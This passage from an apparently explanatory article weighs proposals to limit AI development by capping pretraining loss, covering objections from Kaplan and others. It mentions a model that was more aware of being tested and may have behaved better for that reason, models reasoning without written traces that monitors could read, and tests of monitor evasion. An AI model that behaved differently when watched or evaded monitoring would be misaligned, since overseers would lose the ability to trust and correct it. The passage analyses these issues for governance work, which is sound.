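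Agreeing on the text may be harder, because a company whose models are unusually good at code will want a test with less code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They note that Pachocki had already named four difficulties: comparing companies is hard, loss reveals little about specific dangers, it doesn't measure progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

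### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December, agreeing that companies need shared measures but giving three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone.

The first objection is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5, at 0.876, and allowed o3, at 0.902, although o3 was considerably more capable. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI acknowledges in its post that written-out reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. This objection is decisive against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal mentions "other measurements", which leaves room for a second limit on ability after training.

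Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its pretraining loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so a bad figure would barely hurt the company's business. To get a low score on a broad capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

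Larsen and colleagues agree that companies could game the measure. They conclude that a limit would depend either on good faith or on skilled auditors who can inspect the training programs and data. Even these auditors might struggle to identify gaming, because companies also have legitimate reasons to change how they train. Manheim, however, thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, short of outright sabotage. The two views are compatible if the alternatives are tests that a company designs and runs itself, but a capability index that outsiders measure is a stronger alternative to loss.

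The third objection is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. Heavy training worsens the effects of a flawed practice task, and Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to such tasks.

As evidence, Kaplan published misbehaviour scores for four models that went through the same later training. 机器之心 gives the figures, in which lower is better:

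| Model, from smallest pretrained model to largest | Misbehaviour score in automated audits |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Finished models behaved better when they were built on stronger pretrained models. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also tests only part of the claim, because it varies the pretrained model while holding later training roughly constant. A limit on loss would lead companies to give a weaker pretrained model much more reinforcement learning. A better experiment would compare two equally capable models, one that got most of its ability from pretraining and one that got more of it from reinforcement learning.

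There is also evidence for the opposite worry. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it writes when told to. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors also improve. This reply answers only part of Pachocki's concern, because even a better monitor can't read reasoning that was never written down.

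### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues raise a problem that perfect measurement would not solve. They consider a simple version of the proposal, in which companies agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least a few months. Researchers would keep finding better methods during that time. If efficiency kept tripling every year, companies would have methods three times as efficient as those in their latest models after a 12-month limit. A company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could then advance very quickly.

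They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that does research better than people. Such a system could then build smarter ones despite the limit.

They would still support the limit. A delay is worth having unless the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and the limit might last or be lifted only gradually. An agreement that begins with pretraining could later cover other stages. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

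Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, prefers to limit AI research itself, because companies keep learning even when they can't train larger models. His first choice is a cap on compute, and his second is a delay before companies use new models. The cap is closer to Westover and Sheffield's proposal than to the thresholds in law, because it would apply to all of a company's research instead of a single training run. Better algorithms would still let a company do more under the cap, but researchers would have less compute to find them.

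Kaplan also favours combining measures, with loss as an early warning, a capability index for finished models, and tests of whether models can evade monitoring. Companies would track how much AI speeds up their research and how involved people remain in it. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and a company would wait some days after training a new model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has meanwhile said it will postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

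Someone has to decide when to lift each of these limits. Pachocki would wait for a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, but developers would still have to agree on how well the successor must work and how to test it on models that may detect the test. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue.
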